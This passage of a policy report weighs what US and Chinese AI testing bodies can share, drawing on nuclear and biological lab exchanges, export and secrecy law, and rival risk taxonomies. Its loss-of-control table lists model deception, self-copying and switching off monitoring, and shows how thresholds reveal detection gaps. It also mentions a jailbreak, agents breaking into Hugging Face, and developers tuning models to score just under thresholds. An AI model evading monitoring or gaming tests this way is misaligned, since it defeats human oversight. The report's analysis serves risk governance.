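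An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts because of their possible value for safety. Washington discouraged the contacts anyway, and Beijing broke them off.

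An attempt to revive the exchanges under George W. Bush failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons work, wanted it to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear security agency, could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The Cox Report had also hurt the Chinese scientists personally, because the Chinese public came to believe that the scientists had stolen their achievements.

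A running record of what each side had gained, kept and agreed to might have helped Brooks. The second step of the grading procedure is to state the sharer's expected benefit, and this episode suggests also recording the actual benefit afterwards. Los Alamos had learned part of this lesson by August 2004, when it listed the benefits, risks and mitigating actions for each new area of work it proposed with CAEP.

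Less sensitive work survived through civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive materials, and in 2016 a nuclear security training centre opened outside Beijing. Stanford University also stayed in contact with CAEP's scientists. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and dealt with threats such as nuclear and radiological terrorism. Hecker says his Chinese colleagues at first regarded such terrorism as a foreign problem, and that it took several visits and workshops to persuade them otherwise. The participants worked through scenarios together, which comes close to sharing threat models. They could do so partly because the imagined attacker was a terrorist whom neither government wanted to succeed.

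Even the civilian work has declined. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, says that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). In July 2026, it helped hold an unofficial dialogue at the same training centre.

### Biological laboratories

Biology is a harder case, because the skills needed to handle a dangerous pathogen safely overlap with those needed to misuse it.

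The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. When the country collapsed, Western governments feared that its unpaid scientists would sell their skills. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, using American, European and Japanese money. In *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (1997), the US National Research Council proposed joint American–Russian research on some of the organisms the weapons programme had studied. The Council accepted that this might help preserve weapons skills, but judged that the benefits, including a clearer view of what the Russian institutes were doing, outweighed that risk. The Pentagon also paid for safety training, better locks and alarms, and more secure storage of pathogens.

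Russia opened many of its civilian institutes to this work but kept its military biological laboratories closed. A separate effort by the US, Britain and Russia to inspect one another's sites broke down over the same laboratories. David Kelly, a British inspector who took part, wrote in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that visits to civilian sites went ahead in 1993 and 1994 but the three governments never agreed on access to military ones. Russia also held back materials. In 1997, scientists at the Obolensk institute near Moscow published work on a modified anthrax strain that could defeat an existing vaccine. American officials wanted a sample to test against their own vaccine but were still waiting for it years later.

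Outsiders can't easily establish whether any of the grants kept weapons skills alive, but the political failure is easier to see. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and in 2022 it accused the US of using Pentagon-funded laboratories in Ukraine to develop biological weapons. The same American threat reduction effort had helped those laboratories. An exchange meant to reassure can later supply the details for an accusation, which is another reason to keep a clear record of its purpose.

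The main US–China example is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, published in 2021 by Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. The guidelines set out ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct, covering subjects such as training, research management and care over what to publish. They contain no pathogen data or laboratory methods, so there was nothing to withhold, and scientists finished them while their governments were arguing bitterly about the origins of Covid-19. The guidelines are voluntary, and agreement was possible because they committed nobody to very much. The Biological Weapons Convention's 2022 review conference ended without endorsing them.

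### When safety knowledge could be separated

The table applies the procedure to these cases in hindsight and adds one that helped bring about the Cox investigation. Chinese rockets were launching American-built satellites, and two American companies, Loral and Hughes, faced charges of breaking export rules in connection with the launches. The concern was that China had learned to make its rockets more reliable. Loral later settled for $14 million, and Hughes faced a $32 million fine.

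| Item | Grade that decides it | What the procedure advises | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early PAL design | Low throughout | Share with the rival | The US shared it |
| Later PAL built into the warhead | High: reveals weapon design | Withhold, or offer an older version | The US refused China's request |
| CORRTEX | Moderate, with protective measures | Share under conditions | The US shared it under conditions |
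| Accounting for nuclear materials | Low throughout | Share with the rival | The US shared it, and China adopted it |
| Warhead safety design | High: reveals weapon design | Withhold | The US left it out of the programme |
| Rocket reliability | High: also improves missiles | Withhold | Export-rule charges against two companies |
| Tianjin guidelines | Low throughout | Publish | The drafters published them |
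| Visits to see how a laboratory works | Low for most single visits | Share | China learned how to build better laboratories |

In the cases that went well, people could explain the safety measure without explaining the dangerous thing it protected. A fence, an inventory or an early permissive action link (PAL) works in much the same way whatever it protects. One-point safety is harder to explain separately because it is a property of the warhead itself. Rocket reliability poses a similar problem, since a rocket that can carry satellites without exploding can also carry warheads.

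CORRTEX shows that equipment can sometimes be designed to separate the information rivals need to share from the information they need to protect. The method revealed too much until the two sides limited what the equipment could pick up. This worked because they had agreed in advance that they needed to know only one number. No device could have protected their secrets if they had wanted a general understanding of each other's weapons.

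The last row shows a weakness in the procedure. Hecker argues that China was always more interested in how Americans built scientific institutions than in particular secrets, because knowing how to run a good laboratory stays useful after information about a weapon goes out of date. CAEP later appears to have modelled itself on the American laboratories, and now has some 23,000 staff, its own graduate school and the same main types of facilities. Hecker offers this as a defence against the charge that China succeeded simply by stealing, but a sceptic could argue from the same facts that the visits gave away knowledge that stays useful longer than a weapon design.

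It's unclear how much the visits contributed, since thousands of Chinese students also learned how American science works at American universities. In return, Hecker's group brought home a view of China's weapons programme that no American had had before. Still, grading one document at a time would miss this kind of transfer. Officials running a long exchange should also ask, perhaps once a year, what the other side has learned to do since the exchange began.

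### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The biggest difference from nuclear testing is that developers can use an AI test to train a model. Knowing how to measure a nuclear explosion is useful to a weapons designer, but each measurement requires a bomb, a deep hole and months of preparation. China has carried out only about 45 nuclear tests. In the hospital evaluation, the testers made 400 attempts in one run, and a developer with the same 40 tasks could repeat them thousands of times while adjusting a model to score higher.

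This affects some layers much more than others. A margin-of-error formula is like CORRTEX with its protective measures in place, because it improves the reading without giving a developer anything to train on. Test items with automatic scoring have no good nuclear equivalent. The modified anthrax strain is a little closer, because the same property made it both useful for testing a vaccine and dangerous.

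Ownership also differs, because the American weapons laboratories belonged to the government, so the Energy Department could tell their scientists which topics to discuss and with whom. Private companies hold much of the best knowledge about eliciting and safeguarding frontier models, and they let CAISI test their models voluntarily. If a company expects its methods to end up in Beijing, it may stop sharing them with the government. In the satellite case the risk was the opposite, because companies had commercial reasons to share technical knowledge that the government was trying to control.

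AI methods also change much faster. Roughly 30 years separated the PAL that the US could describe to Moscow from the ones Ding considers too complicated to share without trust. If evaluation methods become entangled with model design in the same way, it may happen within a few years. That is a reason to exchange the simple material early, while it is still simple, and to let the specialists get to know each other as they do it. Supporters of talks can fairly cite the history of the Soviet laboratories as evidence. The history with China is less encouraging, because the specialists there also got to know each other, and that didn't save the programme when political relations worsened.

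## Legal and contractual limits on what can be handed over

An item that passes the grading procedure may still be illegal to share. The grades are judgements about consequences, but the law often depends on other things, such as who wrote a document or who is present when someone explains it. An American official has to check whether the government has classified the item, whether export rules cover it, and whether a company supplied it in confidence. Checking in that order saves work, because a developer can agree to release its own test score but not a government secret.

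### Classification

Under Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and its disclosure could be expected to damage national security. They therefore normally can't classify a university's cyber test, but they could classify an almost identical one written by a government laboratory. They may also classify a collection of individually unclassified items to guard against mosaic inference, in which someone combines such items to work out sensitive information.

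Nuclear information falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it is created, without anyone having to classify it. On the government's reading, this applies even to the work of a private physicist who works out a bomb component at home.

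The courts never settled whether that reading is constitutional. In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction stopping *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. AI models raise the question again because a model with no classified training data could produce a correct detail of weapon design during a test. The Act's definition seems to cover the transcript of such a test, and a careful official would treat it as secret.

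The answer key to an AI test may be more sensitive than the questions, because it confirms which claims are correct. The Energy Department tells people with clearances not to comment on classified information that has appeared in open literature, because confirming a published claim can itself be a disclosure. The Atomic Energy Act's provisions for sharing weapons data abroad mostly cover military allies, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as treaty verification. None of these provisions obviously covers an AI test.

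### Export control

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover unclassified goods, software and technical information. They exclude anything already "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for instance on an open website. Material meant only for Beijing remains covered, so the simplest legal way to share a harmless document with a Chinese institute is to publish it.

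For an unpublished item, the official first checks whether its subject is on the EAR's control list. Most notes on testing method are not on it and can usually go to China without a licence. A cyber test might be, because the list includes technology for developing "intrusion software", with exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. The list also includes technology for producing some dangerous pathogens.

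Whether a licence is needed depends on the recipient as well as the subject. Commerce keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and sending them almost anything the EAR cover, however ordinary, requires a licence. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the CnAISDA members that test models. A note that can be sent freely to one member might therefore require a licence to send to another, so it would be a mistake to email it to the whole network.

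If an American explains controlled technology to a Chinese citizen at a meeting in Maryland, the conversation also counts as an export to China under the EAR (a "deemed export"), unless the listener is a US permanent resident or has similar protected status. Some exports by or for US agencies qualify for an exception, and Commerce has loosened the rules for work on technical standards that will be published. Lawyers would have to decide whether either provision covers a particular exchange.

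### The suspension of access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 Commerce applied these rules to the use of AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive on 12 June to suspend all access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

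The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Commerce later restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of undisclosed "trusted partners", according to Protect Democracy Project's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). On 30 June, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

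Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says such letters are used fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the EAR concerns military-intelligence users in countries including China and Russia, so it is a strange basis for barring every foreigner. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

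The law is unsettled on whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because the user receives only answers, not the model's parameters or code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Commerce could reply that a rival can use the answers for distillation, training its own model on them. But the deemed-export rule excludes the compiled form of ordinary software, even though engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it, and the essay argues that distillation should be treated the same way.

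The essay also discusses a narrower theory from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, under which a single answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for building a controlled item. Commerce didn't rely on this theory in its letter, but a testing body should probably worry about it more, because a transcript in which a model writes a working attack looks much more like technical information than access to a chatbot does.

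A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive, and Commerce withdrew it a week later. No court appears to have ruled on the main question. An American body wanting to let Chinese testers query a closed model, at any depth of access, therefore couldn't be sure whether it needed a licence, and Commerce could impose the requirement overnight by sending a new letter.

### What CAISI has promised developers

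An item can pass both checks and still belong partly to someone else. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three of CAISI's agreements with developers in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The announcement gives no confidentiality terms, and the text of the agreements does not appear to be public. Before sharing a result, an official would have to read the contract to see who controls the scores and how long any duty of secrecy lasts.

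The Trade Secrets Act applies whatever the contract says. A federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of their job. It's less clear whether a test score counts as the company's information when the government ran the test on the company's model, so few civil servants will want to risk disclosing one.

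The developer's consent would normally solve the problem, and developers will sometimes give it, but most readily when the result is flattering. If companies can veto individual scores, a Chinese counterpart will receive a selection that makes American models look safer than they are, and should be told that the selection is biased.

Someone also has to ask for the consent. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A Chinese request, even one for a formula, might therefore end up at that office.

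### The executive order on pre-release testing

Executive Order 14409, signed by Trump on 2 June 2026, adds a second set of promises (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order makes this access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements, and states that nothing in that section of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

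Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified cyber benchmark to decide which models are covered. Agencies may share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't mention foreign governments.

The methods are not public. The White House said it had finished the framework by 1 August but would not release it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to people briefed on the contents, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state of the art". Open models are excluded. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place.

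Protect Democracy Project, an American non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records on the White House's AI pre-release review framework. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. One of the records is the seven-page framework itself, which the government withheld under exemptions for classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged internal records.

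These exemptions limit what the public can demand, and don't by themselves stop a president from giving a document to another government. But the first exemption means that the government considers at least part of the framework classified, which does stop an ordinary official from sharing that part. Giving the framework to Beijing would also make it harder to keep arguing in court that it is an internal record. An American delegate can still describe everything in the published order, including the 30 days and the NSA's role. That is enough to explain how the process works, but not what a model has to do to be covered by it.

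### Chinese law

Chinese officials must pass similar checks, but the restricted categories are broader and it's harder to know in advance what they cover. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets in defence, diplomacy, science and technology, and several other fields. Like the American order, it requires state bodies to protect data that becomes secret when combined. The revision also added "work secrets", which aren't state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. An embarrassing test result from a government institute could easily count as a work secret.

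The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a category of "important data", which generally needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration before it leaves China. Under rules from 2024, a company need not treat data as important unless the authorities have told it to or published a notice that the data is important. It is unclear whether they would classify AI test results this way. They seem unlikely to include a score on school mathematics, but might well include transcripts showing how a model would attack Chinese power stations. The law also forbids giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval. CAISI is neither, though its parent department also enforces export controls.

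China also restricts technology exports, including transfers through technical cooperation. In 2020 the government added several AI techniques to its restricted list, among them personalised recommendation and the automatic marking of exam papers. Applying the exam-marking entry to software that grades a model's answers would require a broad reading, but it may be worth checking with a lawyer.

For cyber tests, a 2021 Chinese regulation bars anyone from giving undisclosed software vulnerabilities to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese tester who built a task around an unpublished flaw in a Microsoft product could report it to Microsoft but not to CAISI.

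China's Counter-Espionage Law gives individual researchers another reason for caution. Since its 2023 revision, it has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests", even if they are not state secrets. A vague answer from a Chinese tester may therefore reflect legal caution more than ignorance. That weakens Sheehan's argument that officials can tell whether their counterparts have worked on a risk by discussing it with them in detail.

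### Three items

Suppose Chinese testers ask for a statistics guide that NIST has already posted online, an unreleased American model's score of 45% on the hospital evaluation, and a multiple-choice question on nuclear weapon design with its answer.

| Check | Published statistics guide | Unpublished score on a closed model | Nuclear weapon question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Clear | Clear if the whole test was unclassified | Probably Restricted Data: stop |
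| Export control | Outside the rules | Probably clear | No need to ask |
| Confidentiality | No company information | Stop unless the developer agrees | No need to ask |
| If a Chinese body held it | Clear | Needs company consent, and may be a work secret | Almost certainly a state secret |

Sharing the public guide takes only a link. If the Chinese testers then ask for an unpublished worked example, that example needs its own legal and contractual checks, and the easiest answer is to add it to the public guide.

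The score would probably pass the export check because no one could learn how to build or use a controlled item from a bare percentage, though this is an inference from the definition of "technology", not a ruling. Whether CAISI can share it depends on the developer's consent. Even a refusal like "we can't give you that model's score" reveals that CAISI has tested the model, which may itself be confidential. Occasionally the developer has already disclosed the submission, as in September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had submitted its Astra model for review.

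The nuclear question fails the first check. Writing it entirely from public sources might not make it shareable, because the answer key would still reveal which published claim the US government believes. An Energy Department classification reviewer would have to decide. It would be quicker to offer a different question, about how a hospital should store a radioactive source, with the answer taken from published international guidance. The reviewer should still check that question before it is shared with the Chinese testers.

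## Sharing risk categories and definitions

Definitions usually pass the legal checks, because governments write most of them for companies to follow and therefore publish them. They are also worth sharing early, because if an American and a Chinese testing body define the same risk differently, neither can make much sense of the other's scores.

A testing body normally keeps its definitions in a taxonomy, an organised list of risks. A full entry has a name, a definition, severity levels and a threshold. In the hospital evaluation, the name might be "cyber misuse" and the definition might be "a model lets non-experts carry out attacks that currently require experts". The severity levels could run from a model that explains how ransomware works to one that carries out the whole attack unaided. The threshold is the point at which somebody has to act. For instance, the company might have to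 add safeguards once the model solves half of the 40 tasks.

A risk category's name and definition show what a government worries about, which outsiders can often guess. Thresholds, which show how much of that risk the government will accept, are usually more sensitive.

### How three lists compare

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a convenient allied list of risks because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. It requires developers of the most advanced models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

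China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 appeared two months later and is much broader. A standards committee, TC260, and the national computer emergency centre released it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in the framework. It isn't binding, but they expect China to turn it into standards much faster than the US would with similar guidance. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

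Also in July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It gives developers of advanced models "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings.

| Risk | EU code | Framework 2.0 | Shanghai–Concordia framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
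| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missile | Biological, chemical |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulating people | Yes | Partly, as a matter of information content | Yes |
| Politically sensitive content | No | Yes, prominently | No |
| Jobs and learning | Not among the four | Yes | Only within a broad class of systemic risks |
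| Flaws spreading from models that anyone can download | No separate entry | Yes | No separate entry |

The Shanghai–Concordia framework is closer to the European code than to Framework 2.0, the other Chinese list. Much of the difference between the lists therefore comes from who they are for. Developers of frontier models need a short list of disasters, while regulators of a whole economy need a long one. An American delegate looking for easy agreement would start with the Shanghai–Concordia framework, but Framework 2.0 is a better guide to what Chinese officials will want to discuss because it comes from bodies under a powerful regulator.

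Some risk categories match less closely than their names suggest. Framework 2.0 uses "loss of control" for an AI system that escapes human direction, but also for "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons, the risk that terrorists might learn from a model how to build them. If a Chinese body reports that a model's loss-of-control risk is low, it might mean that the model won't explain missile guidance, while an American reader takes it to mean that the model doesn't resist being switched off.

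The lists also measure severity differently. Framework 2.0 grades a risk by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The Shanghai and European lists give more weight to what a model can do. A chatbot with modest abilities that handles banking for 200 million people could therefore rank high on the Chinese government's scale and very low on a frontier developer's, and the rankings could be reversed for a very capable model with a hundred users.

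### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "AI safety" for accidents and runaway systems and "AI security" for attackers and theft, though not consistently. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, the most natural Chinese translation stayed the same. China's Ministry of State Security also has *anquan* in its name, and Sheehan and Singer note that the word can cover control of political content.

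China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Western and Chinese ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. Jeffrey Ding usually writes "safety/security" when translating Chinese documents for his newsletter ChinAI, which is accurate but leaves readers to work out which one the author meant. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, for example, he describes how CAICT and the company Ant Group tested the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. They found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes involved "sensitive categories" and called this a new type of content security risk. An American who saw only "6% safety failures" might imagine instructions for explosives, when some of the failures could be remarks about politics.

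Severity labels can mislead too. In 2025, CAICT graded 15 models and rated one "controllable", three "low", nine "medium" and two "high". "Controllable" is apparently the mildest grade, but in English it sounds like a serious risk that is under control.

The US has since added another translation problem. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than any human. The American summit text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), covers risks "related to SI", so a reader who knows only the older meaning could think it excludes every existing model.

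Officials can avoid most translation problems by describing each harm as well as naming it, though no glossary will settle all of them. A description such as "The model copied itself to another computer without permission" is hard to mistranslate. A second translator can also help by translating the Chinese version back into English without seeing the original.

### Liu Chong's proposal for common terms

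Just after the September summit, Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, proposed that the two countries begin with this kind of work. Liu directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report based on the South China Morning Post's coverage, sets out his argument.

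Liu thinks the two governments should first build a shared understanding of new AI risks and let trust grow from there. They would need common terms and criteria that officials, companies and researchers could all use, but would not have to share core technology or model parameters, or adopt the same industrial policy. He suggests three questions to settle: how much autonomy in an AI system is dangerous, which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training because the risk has grown. He prefers responses that become stricter as the risk rises, and is wary of fixed red lines because the technology changes too quickly to draw them clearly.

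Liu's proposal fits the grading procedure well because it leaves out parameters and core technology, which a rival would most like to have. But his questions carry different risks. Both governments could answer the first two in general language that they would be happy to publish. Answering the third truthfully would mean disclosing a threshold, from which a competitor could learn when the other side's developers are likely to stop.

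American officials will also notice the think tank's connection to an intelligence service, which would be very interested in the answers. That is a good reason to give Liu's side only definitions the US would be willing to publish, but not to refuse the conversation. The proposal also isn't neutral, because Liu wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks, on the grounds that many of their best models are closed.

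Several Chinese scholars want something similar but disagree about what form it should take. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects some of their views from May. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) thought terminology and risk frameworks were among the narrow topics that were realistic. Her colleague Sun Chenghao, unlike Liu, wanted agreed red lines, particularly for AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanging evaluation methods but said that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

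Cai's objection is a serious obstacle to a single agreed list, and Washington could raise a similar one. American officials would have good reason to refuse a shared taxonomy that treated political dissent as an AI risk. Dong Ting, another researcher at the Tsinghua centre, wrote in 2025 that defining AI risk had become a field of international competition, with countries and companies each promoting the definition that suits them. She thought this might be a necessary part of learning about an uncertain technology.

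A glossary with two columns avoids much of the dispute over definitions, because each side writes its own and neither has to concede anything. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have already tried this. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides met in Munich in February 2025, proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them. The Tsinghua centre says that by June 2026 they had held 14 rounds of talks and each side had published three reports on terminology. Officials could use these reports as a first draft without disclosing anything.

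Sharing risk definitions has some American support. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for a way to define urgent safety concerns with Beijing. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between government technical experts on how to assess and reduce risks. It would postpone red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. The same order makes sense for definitions, because two governments can compare what they mean by "dangerous autonomy" long before they agree on what to do about it.

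### What a rival can infer from a list

Even a list without thresholds can show what a government fears, but readers can easily infer too much from it. For example, Framework 2.0 includes an entry for missiles that has no equivalent in the European list. The drafters may simply have used a familiar phrase, because Chinese arms-control language often puts missiles beside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to AI Safety in China, a report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to the Cyberspace Administration, uses the same grouping, which makes this explanation more likely. An American analyst might instead conclude that Chinese officials have seen a model help someone design a missile.

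The entry on downloadable models is probably more informative, because a government has little reason to exaggerate a risk that counts against its own industry. Chinese developers have released many of these models with government support, yet Framework 2.0 warns that criminals could retrain them for harmful purposes and that flaws in one model could spread to products built on it.

The risks left off a list can also be informative. Xiao has suggested organising the dialogue around the three categories of the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries. Tsinghua CISS's version gives these as misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks, but the report's first category is malicious use by anyone, including governments. Yeni Şafak reported a similar limit in Bessent's account of possible topics, which included uncontrollable autonomous agents and the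 spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Each government presumably also worries about the other's hackers but is unlikely to put its own on the agenda.

Comparing a government's old and new risk lists can show when its priorities have changed. When the Commerce Department described CAISI's job in June 2025, it gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risks to test for and did not mention loss of control. By September 2026, Bessent was talking about uncontrollable agents. Between those dates, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an exercise, so anyone following the news could have predicted the change.

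CAICT's safety benchmark allows a fuller reading. It has run since April 2024, and companies register their products, take the tests and receive certificates. ChinAI lists the five categories for 2026, each with a test that caught Ding's eye:

| Category | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Internal safety/security | Security of models that write code |
| Platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing models |
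| Applications | Safety and security of AI smartphones |
| Security work done with AI | How far agents can automate security tasks |
| Infrastructure | How autonomously AI writes code |

Two of the five tests concern AI-written code. The 15 models that CAICT graded in 2025 were tested for coding safety, and it rated 11 of them medium or high risk. CAICT evidently worries about insecure code getting into Chinese products, which anyone could infer without asking Beijing for anything.

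None of these tests mentions biological weapons, but that does not show that China neglects them. Ding picked out only a few tests, and the announcement gave little detail. CAICT also belongs to the industry ministry and relies on companies to volunteer, so its list reflects its job as much as the country's fears. Singer and colleagues found other Chinese institutions testing whether models would help with dangerous chemicals. Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025) lists disinformation, stolen data and ideological confrontation among the Ministry of State Security's concerns.

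A ranking would reveal much more than these headings. If CAICT privately told Americans that coding security carried 40% of the marks and smartphones 5%, they would no longer have to guess its priorities. If an American list ranked attacks on water systems above attacks on banks, a rival might reasonably wonder whether the water systems had weaker defences.

### One definition, from harmless to revealing

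Loss of control is a likely early topic, because neither government wants a model that ignores its operators. Kelly and Beall's *Ahead of Beijing* describes unofficial work in Shanghai and Beijing to make preventing it a shared goal. The table shows six successive versions of a definition of loss of control, with invented numbers in the last three.

| Version | Wording | What a rival could learn | Tier |
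|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans should keep AI under their control. | Nothing | Public |
| 2 | Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. | Nothing new, since the EU code has a similar definition | Public |
| 3 | Signs include deceiving operators, copying itself to another machine and switching off monitoring. | Roughly what the sharer tests for | Public |
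| 4 | A model is dangerous if it copies itself to an outside machine in at least 5 of 100 attempts at our test. | How much risk the sharer tolerates, and what score to stay under | Rival, under conditions |
| 5 | A model is dangerous if it can switch off monitoring on our government networks for 20 minutes before staff notice. | How long an intruder has | Allies only |
| 6 | The same, with the name of the network and its monitoring software. | Where to attack, and what to get past | Nobody outside the agencies responsible |

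The first version is safe but nearly useless, as the Shenzhen summit showed. Xi said there that AI should remain under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A stock-trading program that nobody could switch off would break Xi's rule but not the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described, though the two sound alike. Versions 2 and 3 would reveal that disagreement with almost no downside, so they provide most of the value.

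The tier first changes at version 4, which introduces a number. A developer who knew the number could train a model to score just below it, as with the threshold in the contamination note. The two governments might still exchange such numbers if they disclosed them at the same time and kept the test items private.

Version 5 is more sensitive for a different reason, because it describes how slow the sharer's staff are to notice the behavior as well as what the model does. Officials could replace the 20-minute figure with "for longer than the operator's own target for noticing". The revised version could be public.

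The planned channel for AI incidents can't work, however, unless governments share some thresholds. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was still not operational in mid-November. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different triggers. Paul Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents during research.

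Chan's definition is probably the easiest to share, because everyone can see when a hospital closes, and the closure doesn't reveal how well a government can detect an intruder. However, a warning based on the closure would come too late to prevent it. Triolo's definition would give earlier warning, but a government that reports every intrusion it finds also lets the other side work out which ones it missed. The two sides could start by reporting visible harm and let either government report anything else it considers serious, without explaining how it found out.

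## Sharing statistical and reporting methods

Two testing bodies can define a risk the same way and still disagree about whether a model poses it, because each has to decide how much of a score might be luck, what counts as a success and what to report. The methods for making these decisions are probably the easiest kind of evaluation knowledge to share, and a few examples make it easier to judge what sharing them would reveal.

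### How far off a score could be

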